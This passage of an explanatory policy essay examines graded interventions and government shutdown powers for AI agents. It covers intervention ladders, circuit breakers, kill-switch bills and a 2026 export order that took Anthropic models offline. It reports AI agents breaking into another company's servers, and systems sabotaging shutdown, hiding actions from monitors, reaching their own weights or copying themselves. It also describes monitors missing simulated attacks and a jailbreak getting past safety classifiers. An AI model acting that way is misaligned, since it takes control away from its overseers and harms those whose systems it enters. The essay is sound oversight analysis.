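| **Pause:** no new orders; the agent keeps its state | Two wrong orders in a day, or an alert nobody can explain within thirty minutes | Any employee; the monitor if nobody responds | One day, then resume or move up | Factory, warehouse, affected suppliers | Head of purchasing clears the queue and cancels outdated orders |
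| **Isolate and lock:** revoke credentials, freeze the configuration | Signs of an intruder, of access the agent was never given, or of unrecorded changes to its instructions or to suppliers' bank details | Security officer on call, at anyone's request | None; daily review | Bank, developer, all suppliers with open orders | Two people approve new credentials and a configuration checked against the last approved copy |
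| **Stop:** shut the agent down; buyers order by hand | Orders continue after isolation, or no lower tier can contain the danger | Security officer or head of operations | Until someone decides to restart; weekly review | Everyone who relies on the agent | Find the cause, test the repair on past orders, restart at the approval tier |

The manufacturer revokes credentials only at the fifth tier because doing so is awkward to reverse. Other programs may depend on the same keys, and someone has to issue new ones. During an ordinary pause, the keys stay valid so that work can resume quickly. But if a thief has copied them, pausing the agent doesn't stop him, because he can place orders without it. The security officer should then go straight to the fifth tier, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

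Freezing the configuration preserves the evidence and keeps an intruder from raising the spending limits. It also stops a well-meaning colleague from trying to fix the agent before anyone knows what went wrong. Restoring the old credentials would be a mistake, because the security officer can't be sure who else has them.

As with the shop's refund agent, imposing a restriction is easier than lifting one, and after a full stop the purchasing agent returns under supervision. Ladders in general let a manager put off a hard decision by repeatedly choosing a mild tier, and the time limits address this. When three days of approvals run out, she has to give written reasons, lift the restriction, or impose a stricter one.

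If people use the tiers often, the settings probably need to change. Herrmann makes this point about interventions in general, using the example of an office coffee machine on which nearly everyone turns up the water. If buyers slow the agent down every December because orders always double before the holidays, the manufacturer should raise the December threshold.

### Choosing a tier

How bad must the danger look before a stricter tier is worth its cost? Let *p* be the probability that the agent will cause serious harm if nobody intervenes, and *L* the size of that harm in dollars. Each tier has a cost *c* and leaves a share *r* of the expected harm in place. The expected cost of choosing a tier is then

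*c* + *p* × *r* × *L*

and the best tier is the one for which this sum is smallest. Take a possible loss of $1,000,000 and four of the manufacturer's tiers, again with invented figures. The last two columns give the range of *p* in which each tier is the cheapest choice.

| Tier | Cost *c* | Share of harm remaining *r* | Best when *L* = $1,000,000 | Best when *L* = $10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
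| Watch | $0 | 1 | below 0.083% | below 0.0083% |
| Require approval | $500 | 0.4 | 0.083% to 1.5% | 0.0083% to 0.15% |
| Pause | $5,000 | 0.1 | 1.5% to 75% | 0.15% to 7.5% |
| Stop | $80,000 | 0 | above 75% | above 7.5% |

To find a switching point, set the costs of two neighbouring tiers equal. Requiring approval costs 500 + 0.4 × *p* × 1,000,000 and pausing costs 5,000 + 0.1 × *p* × 1,000,000. The two are equal when 300,000 × *p* = 4,500, which gives *p* = 1.5%. In general,

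*p* = (difference in *c*) / (difference in *r* × *L*)

so a loss ten times larger makes every switching point ten times smaller. At a probability of 10 per cent, the manufacturer should pause the agent if $1,000,000 is at stake and stop it if $10,000,000 is.

The middle tiers make it affordable for the manufacturer to intervene when *p* is low, and let it intervene less drastically when *p* is higher. If it could only watch or stop the agent, it should stop once *p* passed 8 per cent. At 5 per cent it would keep watching, at an expected cost of $50,000, when a pause would reduce that to $10,000. At 20 per cent it would stop the agent for $80,000, when a pause would cost $25,000 in all.

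That result depends on the pause working as well as the table assumes. Suppose the agent has already scheduled orders that go out during the pause, so that 30 per cent of the harm remains instead of 10. The manufacturer should then stop the agent at a probability of 25 per cent, and pausing would be worth its cost only above 4.5 per cent. If 50 per cent of the harm remained, a pause would cost more than requiring approval and prevent less harm, so it would be the worse choice at any probability. The figure for approval is just as uncertain, because reviewers who see a long run of routine requests may begin to approve them without reading them.

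The figure of zero for the expected harm left after a full stop may also be wrong. In a chemical plant an abrupt stop can cause a release, and if that left more expected harm than a pause did, the stop would never be the right choice. A pause also costs more the longer it lasts. If it costs $5,000 a day, then after sixteen days it has cost as much as a stop, and somebody should have used those days to find out whether the danger was real. The formula treats *p* as fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of having time to improve that estimate during a pause.

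The formula is less helpful for very large harms. With $1 billion at stake, the switching point between pausing and stopping is 0.075 per cent. Hardly anyone can tell a probability of 0.05 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent, so in practice the formula means stopping on suspicion. Someone who thinks an AI system could cause a catastrophe can therefore accept the whole argument for grading interventions and still want to stop the system at the first serious warning. She and the manufacturer disagree about the size of *L*.

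### Circuit breakers in stock markets

According to Bengio and colleagues, an official Chinese framework for AI safety calls for "circuit breakers" on highly autonomous systems. Stock exchanges also use this name for graded trading halts, which American exchanges adopted after the crash of October 1987. Under the current American rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts trading across the market for fifteen minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent halts it for another fifteen, except in the last thirty-five minutes of the day. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market until the next trading day. The index reached the first threshold on four days in March 2020 but did not reach the second that month.

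China's experience with trading halts was much worse. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for fifteen minutes if the CSI 300 index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached the first threshold, then reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January both halts came within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

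Economists call the suspected cause the *magnet effect*. A trader who fears that a halt will trap her with falling shares sells before it comes, which brings the halt closer. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) shows that a circuit breaker can make prices more likely to reach the threshold. Hui Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) with a different model, in which prices also swing more widely as they approach the threshold.

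The evidence from actual trading is mixed. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), David Cho and colleagues studied the daily limits on individual shares in Taiwan. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one, the case that resembles a crash. In *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2007), David Abad and Roberto Pascual found no such effect on the Spanish exchange. A Spanish share that reached its limit went into a short auction in which traders could still set a new price, so they had less reason to fear being trapped. Both studies concern single shares, and a halt of the whole market may work differently.

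China's failure doesn't settle the question either. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, and prices kept falling later in the month without any circuit breaker. But the speed of the second fall on both days suggests that the design made things worse. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with gaps of six and seven points in the American system, so after the first halt traders knew that closure was near.

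How much of this applies to AI depends on who knows the threshold and what they would lose in a halt. An approaching pause doesn't by itself speed up sales of the parts the purchasing agent buys. But the engineers who need those parts might rush through a week's worth of orders if they expected the agent to be paused on Friday, and that could be enough to trigger the pause. A thief who knew the thresholds would keep each order small enough to avoid them. The manufacturer can make both harder by leaving wide gaps between tiers and by counting total spending as well as single orders.

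Stock exchanges can reopen after a fifteen-minute halt without anyone having found a fault, because the halt is meant to give traders time to reconsider. An AI agent paused for the same length of time will probably repeat what it was doing unless someone changes something during the pause.

### Fast harms and gradual drift

Critics of graded interventions object that some harms happen too fast for a graded response. Perez imagines an agent that sells an investor's portfolio before the investor can read the confirmations. By the time the investor has chosen a tier of intervention, the shares have been sold, and reversing completed trades is slow and expensive.

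A careful procedure can take an hour, as OpenAI's new rule for its own training runs shows. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors are to alert staff within thirty minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff can't establish within another thirty minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. The rule sensibly makes pausing the default when nobody is sure. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, so an hour would have been quick enough there. But an agent that places a bad $2,000 order every minute could spend $120,000 in an hour.

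The usual reply is that tiers can be skipped and that some can be automated. A monitor can impose the mild tiers automatically because little is lost if it is wrong. If the alert itself limits the purchasing agent to five orders an hour, the staff's thirty minutes of checking put at most $10,000 at risk instead of $60,000. According to Axios, OpenAI also wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automating a full stop is harder to justify where a false alarm would be expensive. Where the first action could be ruinous, as with the portfolio, no response will be fast enough, so the investor has to limit beforehand how much the agent may sell.

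The opposite problem is gradual drift, in which an agent takes small, reasonable-looking steps, none of which reaches a trigger, until it is doing something nobody would have approved. Perez includes this among his scenarios of failed stops and considers it more common in realistic settings than open resistance.

A badly chosen baseline hides gradual drift. If the purchasing agent spends 5 per cent more each week, a trigger that fires when spending doubles from one week to the next will never fire, even though spending triples in twenty-three weeks. A trigger set at 1.5 times the original budget fires in the ninth week. This is why the approval tier in the manufacturer's ladder uses the approved budget as its baseline instead of recent spending.

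Drift in the kind of action an agent takes is harder to count than drift in the amount, but a monitor may still detect it. Perez cites a study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. With that much warning, someone could require approval before the agent went too far. Under Principle 7 of the Singapore companion report, such monitoring should run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own account. Developers should also save checkpoints of the agent's memory so that staff can return it to an earlier state. After a slow drift, yesterday's checkpoint will contain most of the problem, so the manufacturer would need to keep some that are months old.

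Deliberate concealment is a more serious difficulty than drift. Anthropic tested its monitoring on forty simulated attacks over ten trials. Axios reports that the monitor missed twenty of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time. A system that escalated only after an alert would have stayed at its lowest tier during the twenty attacks that the monitor never caught. Ordinary mistakes are probably easier to spot than attacks built to test a monitor, but some restrictions should still apply whether or not anything looks wrong. For example, the manufacturer could cap the agent's weekly spending and have a buyer check a random sample of its orders each Monday.

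## The case for a government power to order a shutdown

A manufacturer that pauses its own AI purchasing agent bears the losses from the pause and avoids the damage the agent might have done, so it has good reason to get the decision right. The developer of a model that thousands of businesses use has less reason to, because most of the damage would fall on other people. Supporters of a government shutdown power conclude that someone outside the company must be able to order the stop. They usually want an *emergency power*, which officials could use before the usual hearing or proof.

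### Why supporters would not leave it to the company

Suppose a developer earns $5 million a day from a model (all figures here are invented), and its engineers find signs that the model has begun to tamper with customers' systems. They estimate a 2 per cent chance of $5 billion in damage if the model runs for another week while they look for a fix. Switching it off for that week would cost the developer $35 million and its customers perhaps $25 million more. The expected damage is 0.02 × $5 billion = $100 million, which exceeds the combined $60 million cost of a shutdown. But if the developer expects to pay only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its own expected loss from leaving the model on is $20 million, less than the $35 million it would lose by switching it off.

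Courts could narrow that gap by making developers pay for more of the harm. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents carried out. But damages come years after the harm. And because a company can't pay more than it owns, a disaster large enough to bankrupt the developer costs it as much as an even larger one would.

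Supporters also point out that no company controls every place where an agent runs. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own servers without knowing where it came from. Perez recounts that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An authority that received prompt reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner, although each company knew only part of what had happened.

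Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the main federal bill that month. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the power to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicts that developers who can stop their agents will win customers from those who can't. If he is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build the controls, so his argument supports having a switch more than it supports letting the government use it.

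The same announcement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters favoured requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The sponsors chose which poll to cite, and support for the capability doesn't show how many of those voters would trust a particular official to order a shutdown.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would add a section to the Homeland Security Act. As drafted, it applies only to companies that operate a covered system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

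The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue. A model released in January would have none, so the bill, read literally, might not cover it during its first months in use, when people know least about it. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could close that gap, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that.

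Each covered company would have to be able to stop *inference* (running the model to produce outputs), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would have to report a covered incident within fifteen days of learning of it. The department would also publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown.

Lieu's office says the bill establishes a graduated response, but the text obliges the department only to *consider* requiring milder tools, such as throttling a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent services to an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. The order itself must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which should rule out a full shutdown over a single rogue account.

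Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident *has occurred*. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
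- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The harm threshold is high, but the last trigger is very easy to meet. Even the shop's refund agent would be pursuing an unintended goal if it ran on a covered model and had learned only to close complaints. The bill's examples of loss of control are more serious, such as a system that rewrites its safety restrictions or gains access to its own *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model and are needed to run a copy. But the bill introduces these examples with "including", so they don't limit the definition.

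The company must carry out a shutdown order "as soon as practicable". Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that officials would not get direct access to the developer's servers or a universal switch. The company must preserve the weights and operating records, warn operators and users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance, by inspection if necessary, and reports to Congress.

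A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. The order stays in force throughout, so the developer in the example above could lose $35 million by the end of this step. A company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within sixty days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, so the Secretary or a judge decides when to allow a restart.

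After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, a company can be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general requirements and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an emergency order would be about 14 times its daily revenue from the model. If the model earns more than $7.3 billion a year, its daily revenue exceeds that fine. The fine alone might then not be enough to make the company comply, but the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to go to court, and defying a judge is much riskier than paying a fine.

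Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in, but it isn't clear that the bill would have applied. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "structured testing", while the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Supporters could answer that agents attacking another company's servers have left the test. The model's being unreleased is a harder objection to answer, because the bill covers a company only for technology it offers to others.

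### A button for the company, or an order from the state

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposes a milder measure, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for checking prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the dangers first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. Representative Thomas Kean has also introduced kill-switch legislation in the House.

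The thresholds in the Lieu–Moran bill partly address Paul's objection, because a small medical software company would fall below them. But if the company's product runs on a covered model, an order against the model's developer would still disable the product.

Kennedy's approach resembles California's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy under their control. Developers would have had to write down their conditions for doing so. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an order, but no agency could have issued one. The bill would also have required large computing centres to be able to cut off customers who were training or running models there, which H.R. 9917 does not do in general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it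 singled out models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings.

Two years later, Newsom asked for something stronger. His executive order of 18 September 2026 convened four outside experts to recommend changes to state law, but it did not create a shutdown power. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the experts were asked how companies and the state could make sure that someone can shut down a dangerous model. The order also told agencies to speed up two new laws on independent auditors.

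Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and would have 48 hours instead of fifteen days to report a critical safety incident. As a backup, the state could order a halt when a company refuses to contain a system itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu, gives the main conditions. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control of a system. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency office would investigate what happened after each order.

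California's proposal lets officials act before harm occurs, and it answers the question about duration that the federal bill leaves open. But neither would clearly help with the developer in the example, whose engineers saw a 2 per cent chance of disaster. That is hardly compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and there would be no covered incident unless the tampering already amounted to loss of control. The economic argument for a government power supports acting on small probabilities of very large losses, but legislators understandably want firmer grounds before they let an official shut down a business.

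| Proposal | Who decides on a halt | On what grounds | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | The developer; the attorney general may ask a court | Conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Dead since the veto |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
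| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's judgement | No Senate vote; one senator blocked the shortcut |
| California recommendations, 2026 | State officials, if the company won't act | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | Not binding; legislators return on 7 December |

Lieu wants the House to vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. His party has since elected him chair of its House caucus, which gives him some influence over the agenda if the bill has to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed in each to override a presidential veto. *What Trump has said about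 AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump said before the election he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, though it counts AI among the few subjects with support in both parties.

A separate pair of bills, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, would pause the training of advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bills would delay unreleased systems, which differs from shutting down one that customers already use.

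Federal law could also affect what California may do. As introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since circulated a summary under which stricter state laws would survive, but has not yet circulated matching bill text. Newsom leaves office in January, so a bill based on the recommendations would go to his successor, Xavier Becerra.

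### The law already in force

The European Union's AI Act gives several parties the power to stop an AI system. Under Article 14(4)(e), a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, must let the operator's staff who oversee it bring it "to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26(5), an operator with reason to think that such a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the developer and the regulator. Neither duty applies yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

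Articles 79 to 83 give powers to national regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities. Under Article 79, a regulator that finds a risky system in breach of the Act orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the company doesn't, the regulator may restrict or ban the system in that country. Article 80 extends this to systems that a developer has wrongly classed as not high-risk, and Article 82 to high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Article 83 deals with missing paperwork and markings. If another member state or the European Commission objects to a national ban, the Commission has six months under Article 81 to decide whether the ban was justified.

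Unlike a withdrawal, a *recall* under the Act can include taking a system out of service or disabling its use, so it can apply to a system that is already running. But the procedure grew out of product safety law, and its period of fifteen working days is better suited to a faulty appliance than to an agent that is moving money.

The Commission holds this power over the general-purpose models beneath such systems. Article 93(1)(c) lets it request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. The Act does not require an incident before the Commission makes a request, though the Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer.

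Korea comes closer to a true emergency power. Its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of a central government agency ask a company for an "emergency shutdown" to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to repair, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities demand a suspension. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which deal mostly with unlawful content, allow regulators to suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a violation. The circuit breakers in China's newer safety framework are only recommended.

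The United States has no comparable statute. The June order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models rested on export-control law, and OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request under a voluntary arrangement. Perez notes that the executive order on AI signed that month does not settle who may order a halt. He surveyed forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop or what they must preserve. The Lieu–Moran bill would be an improvement on preservation, at least, because it names the weights and the operating records.

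### What the developers promise

Without a statute, people outside the companies depend largely on the promises in developers' own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if a model outgrew its safeguards. The version in force since February 2026 drops that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI may adjust these requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, an internal body must approve the safety case before a model is released, and a response plan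 may include pausing deployment or development.

By including exceptions for competition, the companies openly acknowledge the pressure they are under, and these exceptions help the case for legislation. A developer that would stop if its rivals also had to stop can't impose that requirement on them, but a federal rule could, at least for companies operating in the United States.

All three documents deal mainly with whether to build or release a model, and much less with halting one that is already running. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to withdraw a deployed model and substitute a weaker one if no interim safeguard could contain the risk. OpenAI's newer rule about unexplained alerts covers its training runs, so it wouldn't by itself require the company to switch off a product. None of these policies gives an outsider the right to demand a halt.

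### Ordering a stop when there is no single switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that a shutdown order would work. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to stop a cyber intrusion immediately. His doubt has some technical basis. Axios notes that a developer can turn off individual servers, but the strongest systems run across many computers. The levels of intervention that Feldgoise and colleagues describe may also each have a different owner.

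The objection is weaker when a model runs only on its developer's servers. Customers reach the model through the developer's service, so when the developer stops inference, every agent built on the model loses it at once, whoever operates the agent. Payments already in a queue may still go out, and a customer's program may switch to another company's model. But the order would still have achieved its purpose of removing the model that caused the trouble.

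The objection is much stronger for copies that the developer doesn't control. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model and run it on their own machines. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledges that the bill as written does not reach such models, which he calls "a difficult problem". Stolen copies and models that have copied themselves raise the same difficulty. The bill counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but if the model has used that access to start a copy elsewhere, an order to the developer stops only the original.

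Perez would address this by requiring the capacity to stop an agent at each site where someone can halt it, and by letting officials direct emergency orders to infrastructure providers. An order could then go to the data centre running the stolen copy, though someone would first have to find that data centre, and it might be abroad. He would also give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence, since an official who can't see what a system is doing has little basis for stopping it. In his study of AI incidents, the obstacle to a stop was mostly legal or institutional when the harm was economic or informational, but mostly technical when the system was an agent. A law that only grants authority would therefore help least with agents, which particularly worry the Lieu–Moran bill's sponsors. For agents, the duty to maintain a working shutdown capability may matter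 more than the power to order its use.

To order a shutdown quickly, the government must also learn of the problem quickly. Under the federal bill, a company could wait fifteen days before reporting that its system had sabotaged a shutdown. California's experts recommend a 48-hour limit, which would be more useful but still slow for an attack that unfolds over a weekend. In the first hours, the company's staff will usually be the only people able to act, and a government order will matter mainly if they hesitate or refuse.

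Thierer also objects that a legal minimum tends to become the most that anyone does. Companies would meet the government's standard and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety", and the public would trust a "false baseline". This could happen. A developer with an excellent shutdown system might let it deteriorate to the minimum that inspectors accept, particularly if testing it interrupts service for paying customers.

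But the size of that loss depends on how many developers would have done more without the law, and Thierer gives no figures for that. His example is the American drone industry, which he believes years of approvals and paperwork held back. That illustrates the harm of requiring too much, which is a separate complaint. Even a modest minimum is an improvement for a developer that has no reliable way to stop its model. Meeting the minimum would not necessarily protect a company from lawsuits, since the Lieu–Moran bill has no clause shielding compliant companies.

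The bill does make his worry more plausible in one way, by exempting non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. There is good reason for the exemption, since a description of how to shut down a major model would also interest an attacker. But customers can't reward the developer with the best shutdown switch if they can't find out which one it is. The department could withhold the technical details and still publish the results of shutdown tests, such as how long each company took to stop inference. It could also raise the requirement each year towards the best result.

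## The case for strict limits on emergency shutdown powers

In June 2026, a month before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US government made a company switch off two AI models that customers were already using. It used an export law, did not need a judge's approval first, and set no end date. Supporters of strict limits on shutdown powers can point to this as a real example, though the case is less one-sided than some of them suggest.

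### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added strong *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that could help a hacker. A *jailbreak* is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

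Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and on Friday the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model.

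At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement as applying "until further notice". The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

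### What each side said

Lutnick explained in the letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, emphasized something different in public. He said that a trusted partner had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model, as reported in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

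Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter contained no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

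Anthropic later ran more thorough tests. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two OpenAI models, could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but the government published no technical evidence to support Sacks's description of a working cyber weapon.

The order also didn't fit the danger well. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a Russian officer, yet the order still allowed Anthropic to serve Americans. It also kept the company's foreign engineers away from the model, which they might have helped repair. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sees the same problem with any control on model weights that bars foreign staff.

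### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

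During those two weeks Anthropic trained a classifier to block the Amazon technique, and claims it does so in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also refuses more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly nineteen days after the letter.

This was a sensible way to restart a system. Trusted users got access first, and everyone else waited until the company had made a repair and government researchers had tested it. But the two sides worked out this sequence as they went along. If the talks had gone badly, Anthropic could not have learned from the order what repair was good enough.

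### The missing parts of the rule

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what technical evaluations he relied on, whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide on restoration. Most of these questions concern parts of an override rule that the June order omitted or left vague.

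| Part | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|
| Action | Clear: a licence requirement for access by foreign nationals |
| Scope | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice |
| Holder of the power | The Commerce Secretary, under a statute that may not cover remote use of a model |
| Trigger | Foreign military use in the letter, a jailbreak in Sacks's account |
| Evidence | No details in the letter, according to Anthropic |
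| Notice | Hours of talks with the company, none for its customers |
| Duration | "Until further notice" |
| Review | Limited, because export-control law exempts such decisions from ordinary judicial review |
| Restoration | No published criteria |

Rozenshtein thinks the legal basis was plausible but far from certain. Export rules cover "technology" as well as goods, and treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the usual public consultation, and had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. But a customer who uses Fable 5 remotely never receives the model itself, and export rules have traditionally not covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests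 that they did not already cover it.

Anthropic complied within hours anyway. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and a company facing those will usually obey first and dispute the order later. An official with weak legal authority can therefore get a model switched off as fast as an official with strong authority.

One of the four signatories was Ted Lieu, whose own bill a month later still left the question about restoration criteria unanswered.

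### Why critics distrust the power

Some critics accept that a shutdown power should exist. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's complaint on 12 June was about the process.

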